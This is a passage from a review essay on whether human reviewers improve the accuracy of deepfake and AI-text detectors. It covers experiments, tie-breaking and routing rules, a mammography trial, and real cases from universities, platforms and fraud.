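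In October 2026 the original team published a successor covering generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The apparent progress between 2020 and 2023 therefore did not carry over to the newer collection, though the two collections cover different kinds of AI.

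Only 171 of the new effect sizes, about 9%, include a score for the AI alone, so most of them can't be used to measure synergy. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, and dividing the work was associated with better results on both measures. The collection covers only generative AI, so it excludes conventional deepfake detectors.

Reviews that do not require studies to score the AI alone can make human-AI collaboration look more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies, most of which reported benefits from combining people and AI, but the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently.

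### A rule of thumb for detectors

Before adding a reviewer with the final say, an organisation should test the reviewer and the detector separately on the same material. If the reviewer is better, seeing the detector's verdicts will probably help. If the detector is better, its verdicts will probably make the reviewer more accurate, but the final decisions will probably still be less accurate than the detector's own. Since unaided people average only about 55% on deepfakes, most organisations with a detector that works on their material will find that the detector is better.

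The rule has exceptions. People did not gain significantly from the weaker AI on satellite images. In one of the face experiments, the detector alone did slightly better than untrained reviewers alone, but reviewers who had its help did very slightly better than the detector.

It also rests on a correlation between experiments. No one randomly assigned the 106 experiments a strong or a weak AI, and those with a strong AI may have differed from the rest in their tasks, participants and instructions. Part of the correlation is arithmetic. If people close only half the gap between their own performance and a better AI's, they still fall short of the AI by the other half, so a larger gap means a larger loss.

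Changing the AI's accuracy while keeping the task the same is a better test of cause and effect. The face experiments by Boyd and colleagues came close to doing this, and their results broadly fit the rule. A similar experiment with trained reviewers, current fakes and feedback would show whether the rule holds for the people who would do the job.

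## Combining human and machine judgments made separately

In many experiments, final-say review loses accuracy because people make poor use of the detector's verdict. One remedy is independent combination, in which people never see that verdict and a fixed rule merges their judgments with the detector's. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the deepfake videos gives some reason to expect a gain, because it suggests that people and the detector relied on different information.

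### What recalculation can show

Most of the evidence on such rules comes from recalculation. Researchers take judgments that people made without help, combine them with the detector's scores for the same items, and work out what each rule would have decided. This takes little extra work and lets them compare several rules on the same judgments.

However, nobody in these studies worked under the rule. People who know that a machine is judging the same video, and that a colleague will settle any dispute, may look less carefully. That colleague would also see only disputed videos, which are harder than average and may contain a different share of fakes. In the studies, the answers used in place of the colleague's came from people who judged an ordinary mix of videos and didn't know which were disputed. Recalculation therefore shows how accurate a rule would be if people kept judging as they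 did in the experiment.

### A second person to break ties

The best-tested rule is the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person breaks the tie when the first person and the AI disagree. Neither person sees the AI's answer.

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten datasets, with about 41,800 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Doctors had judged skin lesions in two datasets and colonoscopy videos in another two. The other six covered deepfakes, news headlines, deceptive hotel reviews, the tone of beer and book reviews, and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, they tried the rule with every pair of people who had judged it unaided, then compared the results with those of people who had seen the AI's advice and made the final decision.

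The tie-breaking rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The average gain was 4.45 points, although in four datasets the difference could be due to chance. The price was a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases by the paper's main account. (Its supplementary figures put the lowest rate at 20%, for expert colonoscopists.)

The gain came from how each method settled disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases:

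| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Final-say review | Tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases): final answer was the AI's | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases): final answer was the first person's | 80% | 47% |

In every 100 cases, final-say reviewers would settle about 7 of the first kind correctly and 10 of the second, or 17 to 18 in total. Tie-breakers would get about 15 and 6 right, or 21 in total. (For four of the datasets, the researchers had to infer how often people took advice, because different people had worked with and without it.)

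Tie-breakers were hardly better than people with the final say at telling when the AI was right (d′ of about 0.48 versus 0.43). The two groups differed mainly in response bias, because tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend.

But siding with the AI in every disagreement would also settle 21 of those cases correctly. On these averages, tie-breaking avoids most of the harm from final-say review but does not clearly improve on the AI alone.

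Tie-breaking also lets more of the AI's mistakes through. It was 11.9 points less accurate than final-say review when the AI was wrong, and 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. Tie-breaking was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. An organisation that employs people specifically to catch a detector's rare, harmful errors might reasonably prefer final-say review, despite its lower average accuracy.

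### The result for deepfakes

The deepfake dataset came from the experiment by Groh and colleagues. On its 54 clips, tie-breaking was 4.6 points more accurate than final-say review (95% interval 1.1 to 7.8 points). Tie-breaking needed an average of 1.42 people per video. Groh and colleagues reported 73% accuracy for people with advice, and adding 4.6 points gives about 78%, the same as the detector alone. This is approximate because the 73% came from only 50 of the clips.

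A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, compared tie-breaking with the detector directly, using a smaller group of 132 participants from the same experiment. Tie-breaking was 7.9 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, but less accurate than the detector alone. The ranking was the same in all six of the paper's datasets, which also covered skin cancer, rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. In each of them, tie-breaking beat even a vote of 15 people. The rule is therefore a good replacement for a human panel, but harder to justify as an improvement on a detector that already works well.

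The rule helped weak reviewers most. It beat final-say review by 8.4 points among the third of deepfake participants who were least accurate unaided, but by only 0.9 points among the most accurate third, a gain that could be due to chance.

Accuracy also depends on who breaks the tie. Across the five studies in which the same people worked with and without advice, a tie-breaker from the most accurate third raised accuracy by 5.6 to 17 points over final-say review, depending on the first person's ability, while one from the least accurate third lowered it by 1 to 3 points. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest saving the most accurate people for disputed cases.

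### The tie-breaker formula

The rule reaches a correct decision in three ways. The first person and the detector may both be right. The first person may be right and the detector wrong, with the second person also right. Or the first person may be wrong while the detector and the second person are right. If everyone's errors are independent and both people have the same accuracy, pH, the chances add up to

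accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)·pH + (1 − pH)·pAI·pH

With a person who is right 66% of the time and a detector that is right 80% of the time, the three parts are 0.528, 0.087 and 0.180. Their sum is 0.795, or about 79%, slightly worse than the detector alone. The same reviewer with the final say would reach only about 73%. The first person and the detector would disagree on 40% of videos, close to the 42% in the deepfake data.

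To overturn the detector under this rule, both people must oppose it. That helps when both are right and the detector is wrong, and harms when both are wrong and the detector is right. Tie-breaking therefore beats the detector only if

pAI / (1 − pAI) < [pH / (1 − pH)]²

The detector's odds of being right must be lower than the square of the person's odds. For each method, the table shows the most accurate detector that the method could improve on. It assumes that people with the final say take advice at the average rates in the ten datasets.

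| Each person's unaided accuracy | Final-say review helps up to a detector accuracy of | Tie-breaking helps up to a detector accuracy of |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 56% | 52% |
| 56% | 61% | 62% |
| 66% | 70% | 79% |
| 75% | 78% | 90% |
| 85% | 87% | 97% |

Tie-breaking becomes much more useful as people get better at the task. When people are right 56% of the time, which is typical for unaided judgments of deepfakes, it has almost no advantage over final-say review by this test. Improving only the tie-breaker also helps. If the first person is right 66% of the time and the tie-breaker 85%, final accuracy with the 80% detector would be about 87%.

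These figures are optimistic, because people tend to be fooled by the same videos. The more often two reviewers are wrong together, the more often they overturn a correct machine verdict. If the covariance of their errors is 0.05, accuracy in the main example falls from 79.5% to 76.5%. *The hybrid confirmation tree* found that people's answers were more closely correlated with each other than with the machine's in five of its six datasets, including the deepfakes, which helps explain why the machine alone kept doing better.

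### When people are close to guessing

If people can barely do the task, asking another person to break the tie is little better than tossing a coin. In one of the ten datasets, participants judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87%. The formula gives tie-breaking an accuracy of about 69%, 18 points below the AI's.

When people saw only the AI's verdict, tie-breaking still beat final-say review there by 6.6 points, because reviewers ignored so much good advice. But when people also learned how accurate the AI was, final-say review beat tie-breaking by about 6 points. People who cannot judge an item themselves can still follow an AI they know to be reliable, but only if they see its answer, which tie-breakers don't.

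Berger and colleagues also compared tie-breaking with final-say review in 16 experimental conditions that involved explanations, and tie-breaking did better in 11. In three of the hotel-review conditions, however, people saw highlighted words or example reviews but not the AI's verdict. Tie-breaking used that verdict, so its better results there are weak evidence of whether explanations help people handle AI advice.

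### Two hundred people and 95 detectors

Tie-breaking gives the detector a full vote, which makes sense only if the detector works on the material being judged. In early 2025 a US judge asked Postiglione and colleagues to make deepfakes from a video of the judge chopping wood. They swapped in the faces of two volunteers, and AI detectors failed to classify the fakes correctly. The researchers suspected that the detectors failed because the camera moved and zoomed and the face was often small or partly out of view.

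To test this, they paid 100 people to film themselves at home doing everyday things, such as drinking from a mug or opening a closet. They used FaceFusion, a publicly available face-swapping program, to make 500 deepfakes from the 500 recordings, and called the collection CharadesDF. For comparison, they took 1,000 videos from DF40, a standard test collection in which faces are mostly clear and turned towards the camera.

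The researchers trained 32 detector designs on each of three public collections, except for one impossible combination, which left 95 detectors. They recruited 200 people, 100 for each set of videos. Each person rated 60 videos on a five-point scale from "definitely authentic" to "definitely a deepfake", so every video received about six ratings.

To combine the ratings, the researchers converted them to scores from 0 (authentic) to 1 (deepfake) and took a weighted average. Each person's weight was their accuracy on the other videos they had rated. Leaving out the video under judgment meant that its correct answer could not influence the weights. They combined the detectors' scores in the same way, then gave the two groups equal say:

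combined score = ½ × (people's average + detectors' average)

A combined score above 0.5 counted as "deepfake".

| Accuracy | DF40 | CharadesDF (home videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Best single detector | 93.4% | 63.1% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

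Postiglione and colleagues conclude that people outperform detectors on both collections. On DF40, this is true only on average. An organisation would choose one of the better detectors, and the best one, which had trained on other DF40 videos, was right far more often than a typical person. It did almost as well as all the people and detectors combined. The case for people is much stronger on the home videos, where even the best of the 95 detectors was right only 63% of the time.

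Adding detectors to the people's ratings raised accuracy by 5 points on DF40 but did not improve it on the home videos. It is more surprising that accuracy on the home videos did not fall, because the combined detectors had half the weight and were wrong on 39.3% of them. However, the detectors' score was more than 0.7 away from the truth on only 0.9% of these videos. Most of their wrong scores were therefore fairly close to 0.5, and a clear majority among the people could usually outweigh them. A reviewer who saw only the word "deepfake" would not know how weak the evidence for it was.

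In final-say review, a detector this weak could make people less accurate. If someone who is right 78.4% of the time took advice from the average detector at the rates in the ten datasets, their accuracy would fall to about 75%. Tie-breaking would raise it to about 80%. If their errors were independent, a vote of three such people would reach 88%, so a third person would improve accuracy much more than the detector would.

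### Confident errors

The researchers also counted confident errors, which they defined as scores more than 0.7 away from the truth. Individual people made them on 19.0% of DF40 videos and 17.1% of home videos, and individual detectors on 27.9% and 31.7%. Combining people's ratings cut the rates to 1.9% and 1.0%, and combining people and detectors eliminated these errors.

Part of this drop is automatic, because averaging pulls scores towards the middle. On the home videos, people and detectors combined were wrong slightly more often than people alone (7.6% against 7.2%), but no combined score was off by as much as 0.7. Smaller errors help if an organisation rechecks items with middling scores. If it acts on every score above 0.5, a wrong score just over that threshold does as much damage as one near 1.

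Postiglione and colleagues attribute the result to people and detectors making complementary mistakes. The people's combined judgment and the detectors' combined judgment were never confidently wrong about the same video. The people's confident errors were mostly missed deepfakes (14 of 19 on DF40 and all 8 on the home videos), while the detectors' were all false alarms (1 on DF40 and 7 on the home videos). This difference is consistent with people's usual tendency to answer "real". But the lack of overlap is weak evidence, because both groups made so few confident errors among so many videos that chance alone would almost never produce a shared one.

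Combining human and machine judgments can help even when the human judgments are poor. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) combined people's reports of suspicious social media accounts with the predictions of AI detectors. The reports had an F1 score of only 0.582, but adding them to the AI predictions improved most performance measures.

### Sending only doubtful items to a person

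Few organisations can afford six people for every video. Routing only the detector's doubtful items to a person is cheaper.

Ibsen, Nichols and colleagues tested this approach on identity photos in *Conditional Face Image Manipulation Detection* (2024). Many countries let people submit their own passport photos, so a criminal can submit one that blends two faces, allowing both people to use the passport. In two tests of 60 trials each, participants saw a trusted photo of someone beside a suspect one for 15 seconds, then decided whether the suspect photo was manipulated and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The manipulations were blended faces, swapped faces and retouching. Some of the 787 participants were exceptionally good with faces, but only about 4% used such skills professionally.

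The algorithm scored each pair from 0 (manipulated) to 1 (genuine). The researchers tried averaging its score with a person's on every photo, and also on only the roughly 20% of photos that scored just below 0.5, which the algorithm had flagged without much confidence. They set the lower limit of this range using one test and applied it to the other. They also trained a statistical model to merge the two scores on every photo.

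| Accuracy | Half the photos manipulated | A quarter manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 65.5% | 65.3% |
| Algorithm alone | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Average of both on every photo | 68.1% | 68.2% |
| Average of both on doubtful photos only | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| Trained model on every photo | 79.0% | 84.8% |

Consulting a person on every photo and taking a simple average performed about 7 points worse than the algorithm alone, while consulting one on a fifth of the photos performed 4 to 5 points better. The scales may explain part of the loss, because the researchers converted a fully confident human answer to a score of 0.1 or 1.0, which would outweigh a moderate score from the algorithm.

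Under routing, people helped by clearing genuine photos. In the test where half the photos were manipulated, the share of genuine photos accepted rose from 60% to 75%, but the share of manipulated photos caught fell from 90% to about 83%, a trade-off that a border agency might not want.

It is also unclear how much of the gain required people. Ibsen and colleagues kept the algorithm's cut-off at 0.5 when they scored it alone, although it was wrongly flagging 40% of the genuine photos in one test. A lower cut-off would also have cleared some of these photos, without human review. In the other test, calling every photo genuine would have matched the algorithm's 75%.

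The study's results support choosing reviewers by test score. The 5% of participants who did best on one test were 4 to 9 points more accurate on the other test than the average of everyone else. Choosing people by how good they said they were with faces worked less well. But participants judged every photo without seeing the algorithm's answer, and the researchers note that automation bias still needs testing.

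### When the detector is confidently wrong

Routing can correct only the errors that a detector makes with low confidence. Detectors misclassified the deepfakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin and the genuine Netanyahu video with high confidence, so a system that routed only low-confidence cases to a person would have routed none of these videos.

The method depends on the detector being less confident when it is wrong. On the home videos, the 95 detectors' average confidence was 81.5% when they were right and 79.8% when they were wrong, so it was almost useless for choosing which videos to send to a person. People's confidence was more informative, at 90.1% when they were right and 76.7% when they were wrong. This is a better result than in several earlier tests of unaided viewers. It suggests that, on such footage, it would make more sense for people to judge first and refer doubtful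 cases to a detector.

Routing looks more promising where the detector's uncertainty is informative. In the main experiment by Groh and colleagues, the detector appears to have given no clear answer on seven of the 50 clips and to have been clearly wrong on only three. If a person decided only those seven clips and was right on 66% of them, total accuracy would be about 89%, compared with 87% if a coin toss decided them and 73% when people made the final decision on every clip. The gain over the coin toss is small, and it would vanish if those clips were as hard for people as for the detector. But the person would have little chance to lower accuracy, because they would never see the 40 clips the detector got right.

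### A randomised trial with radiologists

Routing has been tested in practice in breast cancer screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in the AI group, software sent high-risk examinations to two radiologists and the rest to one. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

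*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that AI reduced their reading workload by 44.2%. False positives did not rise significantly. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the results for cancers found between screenings, which are a sign of what screening missed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 12% fewer of these cancers with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

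The trial tested routing and decision support together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It shows that AI improved on two radiologists, but without a group in which the AI worked alone, it can't show whether adding radiologists to the AI improved the results.

Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to combining independent judgments. Radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's result, and any examination that the AI scored above a set level went to a group discussion, even if no radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found about 2% fewer. Both results were within the margin the researchers had set for counting as no worse than two radiologists.

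Cancer screening programmes have specialist readers, and they also learn about many of the cancers they miss when women later develop symptoms. This lets them check whether the software is sending the right cases to two readers. A platform, however, may never find out that it wrongly passed a deepfake.

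## What is known from review in practice

Few organisations publish enough to show whether human reviewers of possible synthetic media raise or lower accuracy. But court rulings, ombudsman cases, platform decisions and fraud reports give some idea of who makes the final decision, what a detector shows that person and whether anyone later learns if the media was synthetic. The table describes the cases in this section and the Netanyahu video.

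| Setting | Who decides last | What a detector shows them | How the truth may come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | A misconduct panel or official, subject to appeal | A percentage and highlighted passages | Drafts, notes or an admission, but often never |
| Facebook | Meta's staff, if anyone reviews the post | Unclear | Fact-checkers may trace the original |
| Face matching | A police officer or passport official | Possible matches, not a verdict on fakery | Later evidence of identity |
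| Payments | The employee who takes the call | Nothing | The money goes missing |
| Newsrooms | Journalists, sometimes with a forensic expert | Scores from several tools, which may conflict | Other footage, places and witnesses |

### Universities

Australian Catholic University is one of the few institutions with figures on accusations, but the figures conflict. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that internal documents listed nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. Tania Broadley, its deputy vice-chancellor, called those figures "substantially overstated". She said that investigators dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that AI was involved in about half of confirmed breaches.

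These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals involved AI, only about 600 did not. If half of the confirmed breaches were among those 600, there were at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches. Another 1,500 referrals were dismissed, which would leave at least about 3,300 neither confirmed nor dismissed. Either the documents overstated the numbers, as Broadley said, or most accusations led to no clear finding.

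Accounts also differ on how much the final decision-makers contributed beyond the detector's score. ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* told lecturers to treat the score from Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism and AI detector, with caution and to submit supporting evidence. Broadley said that the university immediately dismissed any case that rested on the score alone. But emails and documents obtained by Australia's ABC indicate that the university regularly relied only on the score. When one student, whose essay Turnitin had marked as 84% AI-written, asked for further evidence, the university sent back the same essay without the highlighting. ACU stopped using the tool in March 2025.

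In England and Wales, students who have exhausted their university's appeals can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, describes four cases involving AI that the OIA published in July 2025, and says the OIA upheld three at least in part. (Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* counts six published cases.) In one of the four cases, a student who spoke English as a second language told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The student meant this as an innocent explanation, but the panel took it as an admission of paraphrasing with AI, and therefore as support for the detector's result.

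The OIA chooses which cases to publish, so three out of four is not a reversal rate. According to the OIA's annual report for 2025, 20% of all closed complaints ended in the student's favour, including 13% that were settled. But those complaints covered many subjects, including tuition fees and teaching, and only 5% of the complaints received that year were about academic discipline.

A New York judge ordered Adelphi University in January 2026 to clear the record of a student, Orion Newby. A professor had accused Newby of submitting an AI-generated essay after Turnitin reportedly gave it a score of 100%. The university's violation report contained no explanation of how Turnitin reached that score, according to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*. The administrator who made the original finding also handled Newby's appeal, according to LCW's *Court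 rules that university must expunge record*. Newsday reports that the judge called the university's decisions "without valid basis and devoid of reason".

CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby had not used AI. LCW describes a narrower ruling, that the university's actions had no rational basis and did not follow its own procedures. A court can annul a finding on those grounds without establishing who wrote the essay, so even a successful appeal does not always show whether the detector was right. Appeals also provide no evidence about AI-written essays that a detector or lecturer passed, because students don't appeal those decisions.

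### Social media platforms

On a large platform, a deepfake may never reach a human reviewer. In June 2025, during a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa, Israel. The video received more than 700,000 views, and six users reported it. Neither Meta, which owns Facebook, nor its outside fact-checkers reviewed it, according to *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, published by the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on appeals against Meta's decisions.

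Fact-checkers at Agence France-Presse had already identified a very similar TikTok video as AI-generated. Meta applies a fact-checker's rating only to identical or nearly identical copies, which may be why the Facebook version did not receive the rating. Meta's procedure for labelling AI video also depended on users disclosing their use of AI or on staff referring a post to a specialist team.

After the Board took up the case, Meta said that the post broke no rule and needed no label. The Board said that the post should have carried a "High Risk AI" label. It also asked about the accounts behind the page. In response, Meta disabled three of them for inauthentic behaviour and removed the page. Meta could have investigated those accounts without first deciding whether the video was synthetic.

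The Board's reversal rate is weak evidence of how well reviewers spot fakes, because in two other cases the Board and Meta disagreed about what to do with a fake video, not about whether it was fake. In September 2026 the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a manipulated video in which a health campaigner appears to give advice she never gave. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) acknowledges that the footage was manipulated, but says that its harassment rules did not cover it. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reports that in the other case the Board agreed with Meta that an altered video of a protest could stay up, but said it needed a label.

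### Identity checks

Police forces and passport offices often use software to suggest which faces match, then ask a person to confirm the match. This is useful evidence about reviewers because a person is checking a machine's answer, although matching faces is a different task from judging whether a photograph is synthetic.

*The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgments of how alike two faces look with those of six facial-recognition systems. Nearly 4,000 participants took a standard test of face-recognition ability, and their scores varied widely, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). The University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* reports that better recognisers matched the AI's judgments at least 15% more often, depending on the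 system. Dobolyi concludes that organisations should measure each reviewer's ability, just as they would test an AI model.

That advice is sound, but the study measured agreement about similarity, not whether people corrected the software's mistakes. The best recognisers may agree with the software mainly because both are usually right. They may also share some of its errors, and would then correct fewer of them than their test scores suggest. To find out, an organisation would have to test reviewers on matches the software gets wrong.

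Tests of passport staff suggest that experience on the job does not by itself make people good at matching faces. White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked people to pick out a matching face from lists of candidates that the software had produced. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than either group.

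Skill at matching faces is also little help in spotting deepfakes. The psychologist Meike Ramon has said that even super-recognisers cannot identify deepfakes consistently, according to Biometric Update's *Super-recognizers can't help with deepfakes, but deepfakes can help with algorithms*. This agrees with the small advantage super-recognisers had in the Australian experiment described earlier. A company that verifies customers by video would therefore need to test its staff separately on matching faces and on spotting fakes. Figures from such companies on how often their staff miss a deepfake are hard to find.

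### Payments and loans

In the best-known deepfake fraud, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in early 2024. The employee had received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer, and at first suspected a scam. A video call with what appeared to be the financial officer and several colleagues then convinced the employee that the request was real. Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was a deepfake. The employee discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

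A few months later, an executive at Ferrari took a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive. The executive asked the caller which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up.

Press accounts of the two cases show two ways context can affect a decision. The Ferrari executive used knowledge that the fraudster lacked. At Arup, the fraudsters impersonated colleagues the employee knew, which made the employee less suspicious. Lenders face a similar problem, because fraudsters now combine deepfake video and cloned voices with invented identities and employment histories, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026). The accounts of the Ferrari and Arup cases don't mention a detector, so they aren't evidence of how people handle a detector's verdict.

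Unlike most content reviewers, employees who handle payments eventually learn about some of their mistakes. Money disappears if they accept a fake caller, and a real caller they turn away will probably complain. But a company that hears only about successful frauds cannot calculate how often its staff are fooled, because it doesn't know how many fake callers they turned away.

### What a leading expert can no longer see

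Hany Farid has spent years helping governments, police and journalists authenticate images and recordings. According to WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), he said he no longer trusted his own eyes to verify images or video. PYMNTS, summarising a New York Times profile from June, reports that he had begun to fail his own tests.

Forensic experts may still be able to help. Farid told students that he remained confident in his abilities, but that each investigation takes time. *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back* (Kupferschmidt, 2026) describes his methods, which include checking whether shadows, reflections and geometry are physically consistent. A quick look no longer seems to be enough, even from someone with decades of practice. A reviewer who glances at a video and overrules a detector because the video "looks real" has little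 evidence for that decision.

Careful analysis often comes too late to stop a fake from spreading. Farid puts the half-life of an average social media post at under 90 seconds and says that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over". A platform that waited for an expert would leave the item up while most of its viewers saw it, though a court or a bank can usually wait longer.

### Detectors under attack

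Experts need detectors partly because they can't reliably identify synthetic media by eye, but detectors also do worse in practice than in tests. In Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) speculate that the company's own detectors might be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors had a precision below 70% on hard images, meaning that more than 3 in 10 of their flags were wrong. They also cite attacks that reduced the share of deepfakes caught to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%.

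An attacker can learn a detector's weaknesses by submitting many slightly altered files and watching how the result changes. In Microsoft's experiments, such attacks succeeded 41% of the time against an unprotected detector and 2% after the researchers trained it on examples of the attacks. Few experiments on human review include such an attacker, but reviewers at work may have to correct errors that an attacker caused deliberately.

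Protecting a detector from attackers can make it less useful to reviewers. Young and colleagues recommend withholding confidence scores even from trusted outside users, because an attacker can use exact scores to check whether a change has helped. But reviewers can use scores to decide which verdicts to examine more closely, provided that the detector is less confident when it is wrong. A company can show scores to its own staff and hide them from everyone else, so a newsroom or bank that relies on the company's detector may see only "real" or "fake".

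Young and colleagues also warn of a paradox in which people will trust detectors more as they improve, so the remaining failures will do more damage. They are most worried about fakes that a trusted detector passes as real. They argue this without measuring it, and the experiments support only part of it. When judging synthetic faces and lies, people gave more weight to better AI advice, but much less than its accuracy justified.

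An invented example shows what the paradox would require. Suppose a weak detector misses 20 of 100 fakes and reviewers catch 8 of those, which leaves 12. A better detector misses only 5, but reviewers trust it so much that they catch none, so all 5 get through. Total harm would rise only if each of the 5 did more than 2.4 times as much damage as each of the 12. That could happen if a court or a news agency treated the detector's verdict as proof, but it is much less likely with ordinary posts.

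Microsoft has an interest in one of the alternatives. It co-founded the coalition behind C2PA, a standard for attaching signed records of a file's origin and edits, and its report recommends using such records more widely. The report also acknowledges that the records are easy to remove and that a valid record does not prove the content is true.

### Rare fakes and little feedback

Most experiments on synthetic media make about half the items fake. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

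These percentages may not apply to deepfakes, because finding an object is different from judging whether a whole face or voice is synthetic. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because it would add to people's existing tendency to judge media as real.

Fakes aren't rare everywhere. Turnitin reported that 53.6% of Australian university submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 used some AI, and that 10% were more than 80% AI-written (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). These figures come from Turnitin's own detector and include permitted use, so they don't measure cheating. Farid estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake (CBS News, *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*), but this is one expert's estimate and a weak guide to what a particular reviewer sees. When a detector screens items first,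 the ones it flags should contain a higher share of fakes than the ones it passes.

Feedback could help reviewers adjust, but they often hear only about false alarms, because people can object when a platform wrongly labels their posts as AI-generated, while a convincing fake that the platform passed may go unreported. A reviewer who learns only about false alarms has good reason to become more reluctant to flag anything, even if missed fakes are the larger problem.

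### Why dismissal rates are not enough

None of the cases above includes the detector's verdict, the final decision and the true origin of every item. Without all three, we can't tell from a published rate whether a panel helps or does harm.

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 essays and a misconduct panel dismisses 250 of the cases, about the share of all referrals that ACU reported were dismissed. If students wrote 400 of the essays themselves, the detector was right on 600, and the panel was right on as many as 850 if all its dismissals were correct. If students wrote only 50 themselves, the detector was right on 950, but the panel was right on 800 at most, because at least 200 of its dismissals were wrong.

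A panel may still have good reason to dismiss those 200 cases, since universities should not punish students without adequate proof. Its job is to decide whether there is enough evidence, not to guess who most likely wrote the essay. But the dismissal rate cannot show how often the panel corrected the detector, and it leaves out every AI-written essay that the detector passed. An organisation could estimate how many fakes it misses by adding known fakes to its queue.

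### Evidence from outside the file

Reviewers at work might do better than people in experiments, mainly because they can check evidence outside the file. Journalists matched Netanyahu's café to earlier footage, and Meta investigated the accounts behind the Haifa video. Newby could point to the tutors who had helped him with the essay. Participants who judge short clips of strangers usually have no such evidence to check.

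Knowing the person also helps. A researcher quoted in UNSW (2025) says people can still have an advantage over facial-recognition software in poor conditions, especially with faces they know well, although the gap is narrowing. The comment was about recognising people, not spotting deepfakes. A colleague who knows someone's habits can notice an implausible request even if the face and voice are perfect.

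Outside checks can help even a reviewer who can't spot fakes by eye. Suppose a detector is right on 95% of 1,000 items. The reviewer settles 200 of them conclusively, by phoning the supposed speaker on a known number or finding the original recording, and accepts the detector's verdict on the rest. If the detector's errors are spread evenly, accuracy rises to 96%. But if the reviewer also judges the other 800 by eye, and responds to the detector's verdicts like the 66% accurate reviewer in the earlier example, accuracy falls to about 81%.

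A check may be less conclusive than it seems. Young and colleagues describe a trick in which someone uses an image generator to make a near-copy of a genuine photograph, then uses a detector's correct finding that the copy is synthetic to discredit the original. A reviewer can avoid this mistake by making sure the detector examined the original file. Checks also take time, and the items that most need one may be those with no known phone number or earlier footage.

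## Oversight that relies on a human as the last check

Organisations and lawmakers often defend human review with an argument that seems too obvious to test: machines make mistakes, so a person should have the last word. This backstop argument depends on four premises:

1. The detector makes mistakes.
2. The reviewer can recognise those mistakes.
3. The reviewer will act on that recognition.
4. The reviewer will mostly leave correct verdicts alone.

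### The premises against the evidence

Detectors make mistakes, some with great confidence, as with the 96.9% score for Netanyahu's genuine video. But the fewer mistakes a detector makes, the less a reviewer can add. The latest version of Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human-written texts, so a reviewer checking its flags on similar material would have had no false accusations to prevent.

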